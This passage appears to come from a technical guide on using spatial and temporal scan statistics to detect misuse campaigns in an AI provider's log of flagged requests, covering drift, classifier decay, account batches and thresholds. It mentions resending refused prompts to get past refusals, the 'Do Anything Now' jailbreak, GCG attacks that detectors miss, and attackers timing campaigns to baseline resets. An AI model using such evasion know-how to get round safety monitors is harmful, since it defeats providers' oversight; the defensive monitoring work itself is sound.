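A 10% drift adds about 2 to the score when the expected count is 400, which few scans would detect. When the expected count is 4,000, the same drift adds about 19, about twice the 9.4 scored by the invented window with 70 flags.

In the earlier example, the Gumbel curve gives a threshold of 10.4 for a 5% false-positive rate. The table shows how much drift would raise an otherwise average window's score to that threshold.

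| Expected count | Drift that reaches a score of 10.4 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 80% |
| 400 | 24% |
| 4,000 | 7% |
| 40,000 | 2.3% |

A provider whose traffic grows a hundredfold therefore needs a baseline about ten times as accurate to keep the same protection from false alarms. Lengthening the window has the same effect, because a 28-day window has 28 times the expected count of a one-day window on the same topic.

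One remedy is to ignore clusters with a small proportional rise, however high they score. *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan* (Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2024) recommends a minimum relative risk for health departments that keep finding large clusters with rates barely above normal. A provider could require a rise of at least 20%, but it would then miss a campaign that added 400 flagged requests to a topic with an expected count of 4,000, a rise of only 10%.

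### Neill's test on ordinary days

Neill (2009), in *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*, measured how often scans raise alarms on real health data when no outbreak has been added. The study used four datasets from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. One covered emergency department visits for breathing problems in 2002. The other three covered sales of thermometers, fever medicine, and cough and cold medicine from October 2004 to January 2006. Each dataset gave a daily count for every postal code, with 88 codes for the visits and 58 for the sales.

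The study compared 12 methods, each combining one of three scores with one of four ways of calculating expected counts. The scores were Kulldorff's, a Poisson score that uses only the counts inside the window, and a similar score based on the normal distribution. The simplest expected count was each postal code's average over the previous 28 days. The other three adjusted this average for the day of the week, for the county's recent trend, or for both.

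Neill set aside the first 84 days to calculate baselines, then scanned each remaining day (281 for the visits and 377 for the sales) and compared its highest score with the highest scores from 100 simulated datasets. A p-value below 0.05 counted as an alarm, so a method with the right null model should have raised one on about 5% of days.

For emergency visits, the two Poisson scores came close, raising alarms on 4.6% to 7.1% of days, but the normal score raised alarms on 33% to 47% of days. On the three sales datasets, the 12 methods had alarm rates from 11% to 57%. The table gives the results for Kulldorff's score with the simple 28-day average. The last two columns show the thresholds that would have produced one alarm a month.

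| Dataset | Average count per day | Alarms at a nominal 5% | LLR for one alarm a month | Matching p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 34 | 4.6% | 7.3 | 0.029 |
| Thermometers | 41 | 14.1% | 10.6 | 0.0037 |
| Fever medicine | 1,322 | 35.8% | 18.6 | 0.000009 |
| Cough and cold medicine | 2,428 | 54.4% | 25.0 | 0.00000024 |

One alarm a month means an alarm on about 3.3% of days, so if the null model were correct, the p-value threshold would be 0.033. The threshold for emergency visits is close to that. For cough and cold medicine, p-values as low as 0.00000024 occurred once a month, though a correct null model would produce one only about every 11,000 years.

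The size of the counts explains part of the difference. By the formula above, a 10% drift in a window with a tenth of the county's total adds about 0.02 to the score for emergency visits and 1.2 for cough and cold medicine. Size doesn't explain why thermometer sales, which were nearly as low as emergency visits, had a much worse false-positive rate. Thermometer sales also had strong seasonal trends and varied more from day to day. All four datasets also varied more than the Poisson model allows, a separate problem called overdispersion.

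The day of the week was a large source of drift. Adjusting for it cut the rate for Kulldorff's score from 54% to 28% on cough and cold medicine, and from 36% to 20% on fever medicine. The adjustment used each postal code's own record over 12 weeks, and it helped because the weekly pattern varied from one code to another. Kulldorff's score already cancels a pattern that every area shares, so the adjustment would have made little difference if the whole county had followed one weekly pattern.

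Every alarm counts as false in these rates because nobody had added an outbreak to the data. People buy cough medicine when they are ill, though, so some alarms may have reflected real local waves of colds or flu.

### Calibrating on past scores

If there is enough history, Neill recommends setting the threshold from past scores instead of simulations. To allow one false alarm a month, the provider would scan every day of the past year, record each day's highest score, and set the threshold at the score that only 3.3% of days exceeded. The scores should cover at least a full year so that they include holidays and seasons. If there is little history, Neill recommends using Gumbel p-values, with a threshold much lower than 0.05 if necessary.

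Calibrating on past scores also detected outbreaks sooner. With 100 simulations, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, and many ordinary days of medicine sales already had that p-value, so a real outbreak could not rank above them. In cough and cold medicine sales, Kulldorff's score took an average of 5.4 days to detect a medium-sized simulated outbreak when p-values came from ranking, and 2.6 days with a threshold on the score itself. Gumbel p-values, which have no such lower limit, also took 2.6 days.

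A threshold based on past scores allows only for the kinds of drift that occurred in the past. If a provider launched no major product last year, last year's scores can't be used to predict the effect of a launch.

A high threshold also makes real campaigns harder to detect. The score grows roughly with the square of the number of extra flags, so a threshold of 25 requires about 1.6 times as many extra flags as a threshold of 10. It is better to remove predictable drift from the baseline first. The day-of-week adjustment lowered the monthly threshold for cough and cold medicine from 25.0 to 15.4, so an increase about a fifth smaller would trigger an alarm.

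### A score for general rises

Kulldorff's score cancels shared drift at the price of missing a general rise in misuse. The alternative is the expectation-based Poisson score, which assumes under the null model that each count averages exactly its expected count. Under the alternative, the average inside the window is some multiple q of the expected count, and the best-fitting q is c/b. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then

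c ln(c/b) − (c − b)

when c is greater than b, and 0 otherwise. This is the score from the earlier example with five languages. The rest of the log does not appear in the formula, so nothing outside the window can cancel a rise inside it.

Suppose a log is expected to contain 2,000 flagged requests, and the count in every topic comes in 10% above expectation. Kulldorff's score is then 0 for every window, but the expectation-based score for a window covering the whole log is 9.7. That score would be the same whether a wave of misuse or a stricter classifier caused the rise.

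Neill compared the two scores by adding simulated week-long outbreaks to the real data. He used 1,000 outbreaks for each combination of dataset and outbreak size, and set every method's threshold to allow one false alarm a month. When an outbreak covered the whole county, Kulldorff's score with the simple average detected between 11% and 35% of outbreaks, depending on the dataset, while the expectation-based score detected between 88% and 100%.

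For outbreaks in at most ten postal codes, which score did better depended on the size of the counts. The expectation-based score did slightly better on the two datasets with low counts. On fever medicine, Kulldorff's score with the day-of-week adjustment took 2.6 days to detect an outbreak, and the best expectation-based version took 3.9. County-wide ups and downs in sales raise the expectation-based score on ordinary days, so its monthly threshold has to be higher. For cough and cold medicine, the threshold was 69, compared with 25 for Kulldorff's score.

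The adjustment for the recent trend corrects for this by multiplying every expected count by the county's average over the past 7 days divided by its average over the past 28. In the cough and cold medicine data, it halved the expectation-based threshold to 35 and cut the time to detect medium-sized outbreaks from 4.1 days to 2.8. It didn't change how quickly Kulldorff's score detected them, because that score is already unaffected by any factor common to all areas.

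But an outbreak also raises the 7-day average, so the adjustment can hide part of the outbreak. In the fever medicine data, the adjustment reduced the share of county-wide outbreaks detected from 99% to 83%.

AI providers usually have high counts and frequent drift shared across topics, so Kulldorff's score is usually the better choice for finding a campaign in one topic. They could use a separate chart of total flags to watch for a general rise, and check any rise against known launches and classifier updates. The chart needs its own share of the false-alarm budget.

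### Expected counts from row and column totals

All of these methods need a forecast for each area. In *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005) wanted to scan New York City's emergency visits every day without a forecast. Nobody knows how many people would go to a particular hospital if they fell ill, so the researchers had no population from which to calculate expected counts.

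A crude solution is to use an area's count from seven days ago as its expected count for today. In a test on a year of visits for diarrhoea, this method found at least one significant cluster every day. Last week's count also varies by chance, but the Poisson model treats it as exact. If both counts average 100, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 14, instead of the 10 that the model assumes. Averaging over more weeks reduces this error, but going back more than a few months introduces error from seasonal and population changes.

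The space-time permutation model uses only the cases in the study period. Picture a table with one row for each area and one column for each day. The null model assumes that an area's share of the city's cases is the same every day. The expected count for one cell is therefore

row total × column total / grand total

and a window's expected count is the sum over its cells. New York later used the same rule for coronavirus variants, with branches of a tree as the rows. For an AI provider, the rows could be topics.

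The simulated logs come from shuffling the dates, as in the coronavirus scan. If a topic has R of the C flagged requests, and W of all the dates fall in the window, the chance that exactly c of the topic's requests receive one of those dates is

(R choose c) × (C − R choose W − c) / (C choose W)

This is the hypergeometric distribution, and its average is R × W/C, the same as the expected count above. Kulldorff and colleagues score windows with the simpler Poisson formula, which is a close approximation when R and W are small compared with C. The approximation does not affect the false-positive rate, because the simulated logs use the same score.

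This invented example shows what the model adjusts for. In each of four earlier weeks, a provider flagged 200 requests about computer security, 100 about biology and 100 about fraud. The table shows the biology topic this week after each of three changes.

| Change this week | Biology flags | Expected | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three topics rise by half | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Only biology rises by half | 150 | 121 | 3.5 |
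| Only computer security falls by half | 100 | 79 | 2.7 |

The model adjusts fully for the first change and for the lasting difference in size between computer security and biology.

The model cannot adjust for a harmless change in one topic at one time, which statisticians call an interaction. In the second row, its estimate of the excess in biology is 29 flags, whether the cause is misuse or an exam. This is lower than the excess of 50 over the past four weeks because the extra flags raise their own expected count.

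In the third row, biology has not changed. It appears to have an excess because security flags fell, which reduced the week's total. Levin-Rector and colleagues warn that a sudden fall in cases or testing elsewhere in a city can produce a cluster in this way. They add that small clusters are more likely to come from a real local rise, while large ones could come from either a local rise or a fall elsewhere.

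The scores in the table are too low to raise an alarm, but they grow in proportion to the counts. With ten times as many flags in every cell, the scores would be 35 and 27.

### Shuffling within weekdays

Some interactions between place and day of the week are predictable enough to remove. Kulldorff and colleagues give the example of a pharmacy with very high Sunday sales because neighbouring pharmacies are closed. Neither the pharmacy's overall total nor the city's Sunday total explains the excess, so the scan could raise an alarm every Sunday.

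They solve this by shuffling Mondays only with Mondays, Tuesdays only with Tuesdays, and so on. The expected count for a Sunday cell then uses only the row, column and grand totals for Sundays. For a window that covers several days, they add up the observed and expected counts from each weekday. They now assume that the pharmacy's share of sales is the same every Sunday, but allow it to differ between Sundays and Mondays.

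AI traffic has similar patterns. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025. On phones, health was the leading topic at every hour and in every month. On desktop computers, work and technical questions dominated during business hours (GeekWire, 2025). The share of flags that concern malware could therefore rise every Monday morning and fall every Friday evening simply because programmers were starting or finishing their work week.

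Shuffling within weekdays would remove the weekly part of this pattern, and shuffling within each hour of the week would also remove the daily part. Each division leaves fewer requests for estimating shares. A 30-day study period, which New York used in 2005, has only four or five Sundays. Levin-Rector and colleagues advise against the weekday adjustment when the study period is only a few weeks long, because the estimates become unstable. A provider that shuffled within each of the week's 168 hours would need an even longer history.

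The same method can remove other interactions, but it can also hide misuse. A provider could shuffle new accounts separately from old ones, so that a change in the number of new users would not create clusters. But a campaign that used only new accounts would then raise the expected counts for that group and look less unusual. New York's health department avoids adjusting for patients' characteristics because doing so could hide an outbreak in one group of people.

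### Gaps and duplicates in the data

New York received visit records from 38 hospitals, and the records for some days were incomplete. When Kulldorff and colleagues first ran the permutation scan, it produced several highly significant clusters caused by missing data that nobody had noticed.

A gap in the data can create a false cluster in two ways. If a hospital sends no data this week, the city's total falls and every other hospital seems to have too many patients. If the hospital sent no data during part of the baseline period but is reporting normally now, its current count looks too high.

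The health department used three repairs, depending on where the gap fell:

1. If a hospital had no data for any of the last seven days, they removed it from the whole analysis.
2. If a hospital had complete data for the last seven days but gaps in the 23 days before, they removed the affected days for all hospitals.
3. If a hospital had gaps on only some of the last seven days, they removed those days and all earlier days that fell on the same weekdays, for that hospital only. This works only when the scan also shuffles within weekdays.

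Duplicate records cause the opposite error. Of the 17 *Salmonella* clusters that Greene and colleagues found with their tree-temporal scan, two appeared only because a laboratory had sequenced more than one sample from the same patient.

A provider's log can have the same faults. A classifier might stop running for one app for an afternoon, or a server might write the same rows twice. The scan can help find such faults if the provider also searches for windows with too few flags. New York does this to identify laboratories that have stopped reporting. The provider should also end the study period on the last day with complete data. For COVID-19, New York ended the study period three days before the date of the scan.

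### What drifts in an AI provider's log

Changes in use are often large and local. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* reports that multimedia requests grew from 2% of messages to just over 7% in a year, with a spike in April 2025 after the release of new image-generation features. If flags grew in proportion, a baseline from the year before would be too low by a factor of 3.5. A window with an expected count of 100 would then score almost 190.

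Term dates affect the topics that students ask about. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) found that questions to a computer science course assistant typically peaked before midterm and final exams and dropped during the autumn break. For a general provider, exams would increase flags on chemistry or computer security but not on most other topics. Term dates also differ between countries and universities, so no single calendar adjustment would cover them.

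New users can change the mix of topics even if nobody changes their habits. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* followed Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. Text generation grew from 6.1% of conversations to 11.6%, while simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2%. Individual users changed very little, and most of the shift came from newcomers who differed from earlier users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found more change among individuals, who discussed a wider range of topics over time and talked more often about health and mental health.

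Even a gradual shift can matter when counts are large. At the average growth rate in the Copilot data, a 28-day moving average for text generation would always be about 5.5% too low. If flags grew at the same rate as conversations, the drift would add 6 to the score of a one-day window with an expected count of 4,000.

AI providers have one advantage over health departments, because they can adjust each topic's baseline for its traffic. This accounts for a launch that brings in more requests of the same kind. Kulldorff and colleagues expect a Poisson scan with excellent population data to perform better than their permutation scan. Levin-Rector and colleagues similarly suggest counting negative tests when the amount of testing varies a lot.

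Adjusting the baseline for traffic volume does not help when the share of requests that are flagged changes. Exam season may bring chemistry students whose questions trigger the classifier more often than those of the usual users. A new feature may attract requests unlike those the classifier was trained on.

### When the classifier changes or falls behind

Classifiers can also become less accurate without anyone changing them, because attackers change their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data and tested it on the next nine. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

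Their data covered February to December 2023 and included about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from WildChat. They simulated most of the jailbreak traffic by drawing ten jailbreaks for each day from a website where users voted for the prompts that worked. On average, half of the draws imitated novices, who favoured prompts with the most votes, and half imitated experienced users, who favoured prompts that were gaining votes fastest. They then added a harmful question to each prompt. The timing of the decay therefore depends on how well votes represent real use.

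On its own, a fall in the detection rate from 99.8% to 94.5% would lower the number of flagged jailbreaks by about 5% over nine months. That is slow enough for a moving average to follow, but detection can fall much further for some kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues also tested GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of odd-looking text to a request. The training data contained no GCG attacks, and even a detector they retrained every week caught only 12% of the attempts.

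A provider that later fixed such a weakness would create a cluster. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a week with a method that the classifier catches 12% of the time, so it flags 120. If the provider retrains the classifier to catch 99%, the weekly count rises to 990 and the score exceeds 1,000, although the attackers have done nothing new. The alarm would be useful if it led staff to the campaign, but they would be wrong to conclude that the campaign had just begun.

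Changes in which jailbreaks are popular can also make a scan's results misleading. In the simulated traffic, the most popular prompts changed during the year while the number of attempts per day from the voting website stayed fixed. A scan with one window for each style of jailbreak would report each new favourite as a cluster. That is useful to a provider looking for new jailbreaks, but it is a false alarm for a provider checking whether misuse is rising.

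Weekly retraining prevented most of the decay. The detector trained on its own labels from the previous week, with no new human labels. Over the whole dataset it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with about 4% for the detector that was never retrained. However, each new classifier can shift the baseline that a scan relies on. If a topic receives 4 million harmless requests, a rise in the classifier's false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11% adds 400 wrong flags to the usual 4,000. This 10% drift produces a scan score of about 19.

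The safest response is to run the new classifier on old requests and recalculate the expected counts before the new version goes live. Like a change of topic tree, this requires the text of the old requests, so a 30-day retention period would limit the recalculated baseline to a month of data.

A provider can also watch the classifier's scores for signs of drift. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. The monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It detected 87% of the changes that Leong introduced, after an average of about 40 requests with the 100-score window.

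Most of those changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the monitor could have been responding to more misuse instead of a less accurate classifier. The monitor also had the same weakness as the scans of medicine sales. On mixed traffic like a real service's, it raised false alarms 5.4 times as often as intended until Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic. This shows that a threshold set on uniform data can fail on the output of AI safety classifiers, although it was not a test of Kulldorff's scan.

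### How much history to keep

A rolling baseline drops its oldest day each time it adds a new one, so it gradually adjusts to lasting changes. Levin-Rector and colleagues suggest a study period at least three times as long as the longest window. New York's health department uses a year of data and windows of up to 30 days in its standard scan. For COVID-19, the department shortened the study period to 63 days because access to testing was changing quickly.

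After a sudden change, even a rolling baseline stays wrong until the old data drop out. The alternative is to reset the baseline so that it starts after the change. When the coronavirus variant XBB.1.5 quickly became the main signal in New York, it could have obscured newer variants. Greene and colleagues restarted the study period from when the variant's share of cases stabilised, and returned to a rolling 12-week period once 12 weeks had passed. Levin-Rector and colleagues recommend the same approach when laboratories adopt a new test that finds more cases.

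A provider could reset its baseline after every major classifier update, but this would weaken the scan for a while. On the third day after a reset, a three-day window covers the entire study period, so under the permutation model every topic's expected count equals its observed count and no topic can score above 0. By the rule of three, the provider would need three weeks of new data to search for week-long campaigns. An attacker who knew the update schedule could exploit this, which is another reason to recalculate old flags instead of discarding them.

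A rolling baseline can also absorb misuse that grows slowly. In an invented example, a topic starts with 100 flagged requests a day, and a campaign makes the total grow by 2% a week. After a year the topic has 280 flags a day. But each day's count is only about 4% above the average of the previous 28 days, so even the count of 280 adds only about 0.2 to the score. The same count would add 108 if it were compared with a fixed baseline from a year earlier, but a fixed baseline would also treat a year of harmless growth as misuse.

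*Simulation of Legionnaires' disease prospective spatiotemporal cluster detection* found this weakness in New York's permutation scan. The scan detected two larger simulated outbreaks but missed a small one that grew slowly. For the slower of the two detected outbreaks, a maximum window of 180 days with a two-year baseline worked better than a maximum of 30 days with a one-year baseline. The study recommends running both versions but notes that this searches the shorter windows twice without correcting for it.

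Past misuse left in the baseline causes a similar problem. Suppose a topic normally has 100 flagged requests a week, but a campaign last month added 1,200. The 12-week average is then 200, so a week in which a second campaign doubled the normal count would look ordinary. Levin-Rector and colleagues recommend removing major past outbreaks from the baseline period. A provider could remove the flagged requests of accounts it has banned, so that the same operator would stand out if they returned with new accounts.

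## What happens when one source sends many flagged requests?

The Poisson and Bernoulli models treat every request as an independent event, but in a usage log, one person or program often sends many flagged requests in a row. Counts then vary more than the models predict (overdispersion), so a scan can raise too many false alarms even when the baseline is right on average.

### Why flagged requests come in batches

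Some people resend a prompt after the model refuses it. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) studied people who used a chatbot to write stories. After a refusal, 17% of their sensitive prompts repeated the same text, compared with 8% after an answer. Resending got past the refusal about 36% of the time for the average user. *RAW* (2026) describes a user who sent the same jailbreak prompt twice, word for word, giving up when the model refused and continuing when it answered. A classifier that flags such a prompt once will probably flag every copy.

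A long conversation can also produce many flagged requests. In *WildChat*, 3.7% of conversations had more than ten exchanges, and each request included the whole conversation so far. A classifier that reads all of it could flag every later request because of one early message.

Scripts produce the largest batches. In *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026), Nixon, Durbin and colleagues analysed 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of one platform. About half the time, a user's next request to the same model arrived within 0.1 seconds, too fast for a person typing. *ServeGen* (2025) found that 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests in one workload on Alibaba's cloud.

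These traffic figures cover all requests, and batches of flagged requests could be larger or smaller. Some traffic is also close to Poisson. *ServeGen* found no bursts in a day of role-playing requests, and a Poisson process roughly fitted the arrivals at two reasoning models. A provider therefore has to measure overdispersion in its own log.

### How batches inflate the variance

Suppose the number of sources that send flagged requests in a window follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. Each source independently sends m flagged requests, where m varies by source.

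Sort the sources by how many requests they send, and let p_k be the share that send exactly k. The number of these sources has a mean and a variance of λp_k. Each one adds k requests, so together they add kλp_k to the expected count. They add k²λp_k to the variance, because multiplying a count by k multiplies its variance by k². Adding up all the groups gives

expected count = λE[m] and variance = λE[m²]

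where E means the average over sources. In the Poisson model the variance equals the expected count, so the true variance is larger by a factor of

E[m²]/E[m]

Suppose 95% of sources send one flagged request and 5% send 50. Then E[m] is 0.95 + 2.5 = 3.45, and E[m²] is 0.95 + 125 = 125.95. The variance is about 36.5 times the Poisson value, and the standard deviation is about six times the Poisson value.

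The factor is also the average size of the batch that a randomly chosen flagged request belongs to. Heavy sources make up 5% of the sources but send 72% of the flagged requests, so most of these requests belong to a batch of 50.

The factor is at least the average of m, the number of requests that a source sends inside the window. In *WildChat*, 211 users sent the most common of seven shared jailbreak prompts 3,903 times in about 13 months, an average of 18.5 times each. Even if those users acted independently, the variance of the total would be at least 18.5 times that of a Poisson count with the same mean. The factor would be smaller for a one-day window, because a source sends fewer requests in a day than in 13 months.

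### Why the p-values come out too small

For a window with a large count, the LLR is about half the square of the number of Poisson standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value. The threshold of 10.4 from the earlier example therefore corresponds to an excess of about 4.6 standard deviations. If the variance is four times the Poisson value, the true standard deviation is twice as large, so the same excess is only about 2.3 standard deviations.

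| Variance compared with Poisson | Chance that one large ordinary window passes 10.4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 390,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 4 | 1 in 90 |
| 36.5 | 1 in 4 |

Suppose the 2,000 flagged requests in the invented log came from 579 accounts, of which 550 sent one each and 29 sent 50 each. The window with 70 flags was expected to have 40. When each flag independently had a 2% chance of landing there, the probability of 70 or more was 9 in a million. If each account instead has a 2% chance of landing there with all its flags, that probability is about 12%, because two heavy accounts are enough to reach 70.

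Shuffling single requests does not reveal this because it scatters each heavy account's 50 requests across the log. The simulated logs therefore contain almost no batches, while the real log contains 29. A single heavy account in a small window with an expected count of one scores 147, far above anything the simulations would produce.

Monte Carlo calibration doesn't remove the problem, because the simulations also assume that cases occur independently. People sometimes assume otherwise. For example, *Detection of Clostridium difficile infection clusters, using the temporal scan statistic*, a study of infections in a Canadian hospital, argued that the p-values needed no correction for overdispersion because they came from simulation and not from an assumed distribution.

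### What correlation did to Kulldorff's scan

Overdispersion can also come from correlation between neighbouring counts, which affects a scan because the scan adds those counts together. If a window covers k cells with equal variances, and each pair of cells has correlation r, the variance of the total is 1 + (k − 1)r times what it would be if the cells were independent. With 20 cells and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 2.9, even though each cell's count could look Poisson by itself.

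Loh and Zhu (2007), in *Accounting for spatial correlation in the scan statistic*, measured the effect on false alarms. They simulated disease counts in the 32 counties of New Mexico, using real populations but no planted clusters. The rate in each county varied randomly, with a standard deviation between 1% and 10%, and nearby counties tended to have similar rates. They ran SaTScan on 1,000 datasets for each combination of settings.

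When the rates did not vary, about 1% of datasets had a p-value of 0.01 or less, as expected. Variation in the rates raised that share to as much as 80%, and even a standard deviation of 1% could raise it to 7%.

The false-positive rate was too high when the counties' rates varied independently, and it rose further with some correlation between neighbours. Very strong correlation brought it down again, because all the counties' rates then rose and fell together, and a shared rise doesn't affect Kulldorff's score. Loh and Zhu varied the rates and did not simulate repeat events, so their percentages don't apply to batches of requests. Their results show that a small departure from the null model can make the false-positive rate far too high.

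*Spatial Autoregressive Models for Scan Statistic* (2019) found that as correlation increased, the ordinary scan raised many more false alarms and also identified less of the true cluster. Estimating the correlation and removing it from the data before scanning kept the false-positive rate at the intended level.

### Counting accounts instead of requests

The simplest remedy for batches is to count each account once per window, however many flagged requests it sends. A compromise is to cap each account's contribution at, say, five flagged requests per window. The table compares these choices for two invented windows, each with an expected count of one flagged request. One has a single account with 50 flags, and the other has ten accounts with one flag each.

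| What the scan counts | LLR for one account with 50 flags | LLR for ten accounts with one flag each |
|---|---|---|
| Every flagged request | 147 | 14.0 |
| At most five per account | 8.7 | 24.0 |
| Each account once | 0.5 | 25.8 |

A scan that counts requests ranks the single account far above the group, while one that counts accounts ranks the group higher. A provider that already keeps a running score for each customer will probably find the single account anyway, so the scan is more useful for finding the group.

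Counting sources instead of requests loses information about intensity, because a source with ten flagged requests counts the same as a source with one. Rosychuk and Stuber (2010), in *An exact test to detect geographic aggregations of events*, studied 764 adolescents in Alberta who made 852 emergency visits for self-inflicted injuries. Counting patients and counting visits each found 15 areas with an excess, but four areas on each list were missing from the other.

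Account counts are also awkward to compute. An account that appears on both Monday and Tuesday counts only once in a two-day window, so the provider can't get the total by adding the daily counts.

A provider could instead remove heavy sources altogether, as *Adopt ≠ Adapt* did with internet addresses that had more than 161 conversations. This made sense for a study of ordinary users, but in a search for misuse it could remove the attacker's requests from the data.

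### Shuffling whole accounts

Another remedy is to keep each account's requests together in the simulations. Rosychuk and Chang (2013), in *A spatial scan statistic for compound Poisson data*, did this with emergency patients. They assigned each patient to a random area, with probability proportional to the area's population, and moved all the patient's visits there. For the 579 accounts above, this procedure gives the correct figure of 12%.

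Evidence from a related test suggests that this works when batches are small. Rosychuk and Stuber tested areas one at a time, using probabilities that keep each person's visits together. In their simulations, the false-positive rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the intended rate. But by the formula above, their batches inflated the variance by a factor of two at most, far less than 36.5.

Shuffling accounts corrects the false-positive rate, but the request count is still a poor score. Almost every simulated log would have a heavy account in some small window, so the threshold would rise above 147, and the group of ten accounts, which scores 14.0, would go undetected. It is better to use both remedies, by scoring windows on accounts or capped counts and calibrating the scores by shuffling whole accounts.

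Accounts that are active for weeks are hard to shuffle in time. The provider could split their requests into sessions and give each session a new date. But if a script runs every night for a week, this scatters its seven sessions and again makes the p-value too small. Shuffling whole accounts also leaves fewer units to move. If one account sends most of the flags in a topic, the simulations contain little information about how that topic normally varies.

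### Models that allow extra variance

The third option is to replace the Poisson model, for example with a quasi-Poisson model, which assumes that the variance is a fixed multiple of the mean and estimates that multiple from the data. In *Spatial scan statistics with overdispersion*, Zhang, Zhang and Lin found that a scan based on this model greatly reduced false alarms in simulations.

In its simplest form, the correction divides every LLR by the estimated factor. With a factor of 36.5, the single account's score falls from 147 to 4.0, which is too low to raise an alarm. But the score for the ten accounts also falls, from 14.0 to 0.4, because using one factor for the whole log lowers the score of a group of separate accounts when other accounts send batches.

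The negative binomial model in its usual form suits data whose underlying rate varies from place to place or day to day, rather than data with batches of requests from one source. If the rate has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, the variance is twice the Poisson value at an expected count of 100 and 101 times at 10,000. With batches, the ratio is the same at both counts if the mix of sources is the same. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Crowdsourced Data to Detect Established Tick Populations* tested for overdispersion before scanning, found it, and switched to a negative binomial scan. Testing first is good practice, but the negative binomial model does not by itself account for correlation between neighbours.

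Rosychuk and Chang's compound Poisson model describes batches directly, with one distribution for the number of people and another for the number of events per person. They tested it on 100 simulated datasets with several planted clusters. In 83 of the datasets, it picked the cluster they had expected to be strongest, compared with 59 for Kulldorff's scan of events and 55 for his scan of people. The test did not measure how often the scans raised false alarms.

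The model took about three to five hours on a year of data with at most 300 windows, while SaTScan took seconds. In *A Spatial Scan Statistic for Compound Poisson Data*, Chang and Rosychuk (2015) sped up the calculation by using a special case that leads to the negative binomial distribution. For a provider with millions of windows, counting accounts is still much easier.

### When the correlation is the campaign

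All these corrections face a serious objection. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2013) argue in *A Scan Statistic for Binary Outcome Based on Hypergeometric Probability Model* that a search for disease clusters should not adjust for correlation between nearby places, because that correlation is what produces the clusters. Adjusting for it could remove a real outbreak from the results along with the noise.

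Loh and Zhu scanned chickenpox cases in 22 French regions over 117 four-week periods. The ordinary scan gave a p-value of 0.05 or less in 109 of the periods, which makes it useless as an alarm. After they added variation and correlation estimated from the previous year to the null model, only two periods remained, fewer than the roughly six expected by chance. Chickenpox is contagious, so the year they used as normal presumably contained outbreaks, and the corrected scan could detect only something worse than those.

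A provider can make the same mistake more easily if it estimates the variance from the period it is testing. Suppose a topic receives 100 flagged requests a day with Poisson variation, and a campaign doubles the count on three days out of 30. The estimated variance over the month is then about nine times the mean. A day with 200 flags is ten standard deviations above normal under the Poisson model, but only 2.8 standard deviations above the month's average under the new estimate. The provider should estimate the variance from earlier periods, after removing known campaigns.

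Repetition from one account can also be a warning sign. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) treats many close variants of refused prompts as a strong indicator that someone is refining a jailbreak. But ordinary users also resend refused prompts, so a few copies are weak evidence. A separate monitor for each account can look for long runs of variants. The scan can then treat repetition within an account as noise and look for accounts that act together.

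Dividing the work this way answers much of Zhao and colleagues' objection. Shuffling whole accounts preserves the links within each account but breaks those between accounts. If many accounts turn to the same topic in the same week, the real log scores higher than the simulated ones, and the scan raises an alarm. An operator who spreads requests over more accounts to stay under each account's limit also raises the account count.

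A quick way to check an alarm from a scan of requests is to remove the account with the most flags and score the window again. In the example above, the score for the window with one heavy account drops to zero, while the window with ten accounts still scores 11.8.

Accounts can act at the same time without working together. Nixon and colleagues found a model that few people used until many users became active at similar moments mid-month. They suggest these could be related accounts or coordinated applications, perhaps spreading traffic to stay within the platform's limits. A class assignment could produce the same pattern.

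Identical text doesn't show that accounts belong to one operator either. In *WildChat*, 531 users sent the jailbreak prompt known as "Do Anything Now", and many jailbreak prompts in the data were exact copies of ones circulating online. Those users could have copied the prompt from the same websites. Investigators need other evidence, such as a shared payment card.

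## How should the threshold be set, and how large a rise can then be detected?

Drift and batches of requests push up the scores of ordinary traffic, so a threshold taken from simulated logs will often be too low for a real one. Neill advised taking the threshold from past scores when at least a year of history is available. But a higher threshold misses more campaigns, so the provider also has to find out how large a rise the scan can still detect.

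### Replaying past days

For an AI provider, the procedure could have five steps.

1. Decide how many false alarms the team can review, for example one a month.
2. Fix the list of windows, the score, the method for expected counts and the version of the classifier. Run that version on the old requests too.
3. Scan each past day as if it were today, using only the data available at the time, and write down the day's top score.
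4. Take the earlier part of this record and set the threshold at the score that the tolerated share of days exceeded. One alarm a month is 3.3% of days.
5. Count the alarms that this threshold would have raised on the later days.

An easy mistake in the third step is to let the baseline for 3 March, say, include requests from April. The expected counts will then be more accurate than they could have been on the day, and the threshold will be too low for live use. Ignoring delays in the data has a similar effect. Neill lists delays in entering and reporting data among the things that a replay of medicine sales left out.

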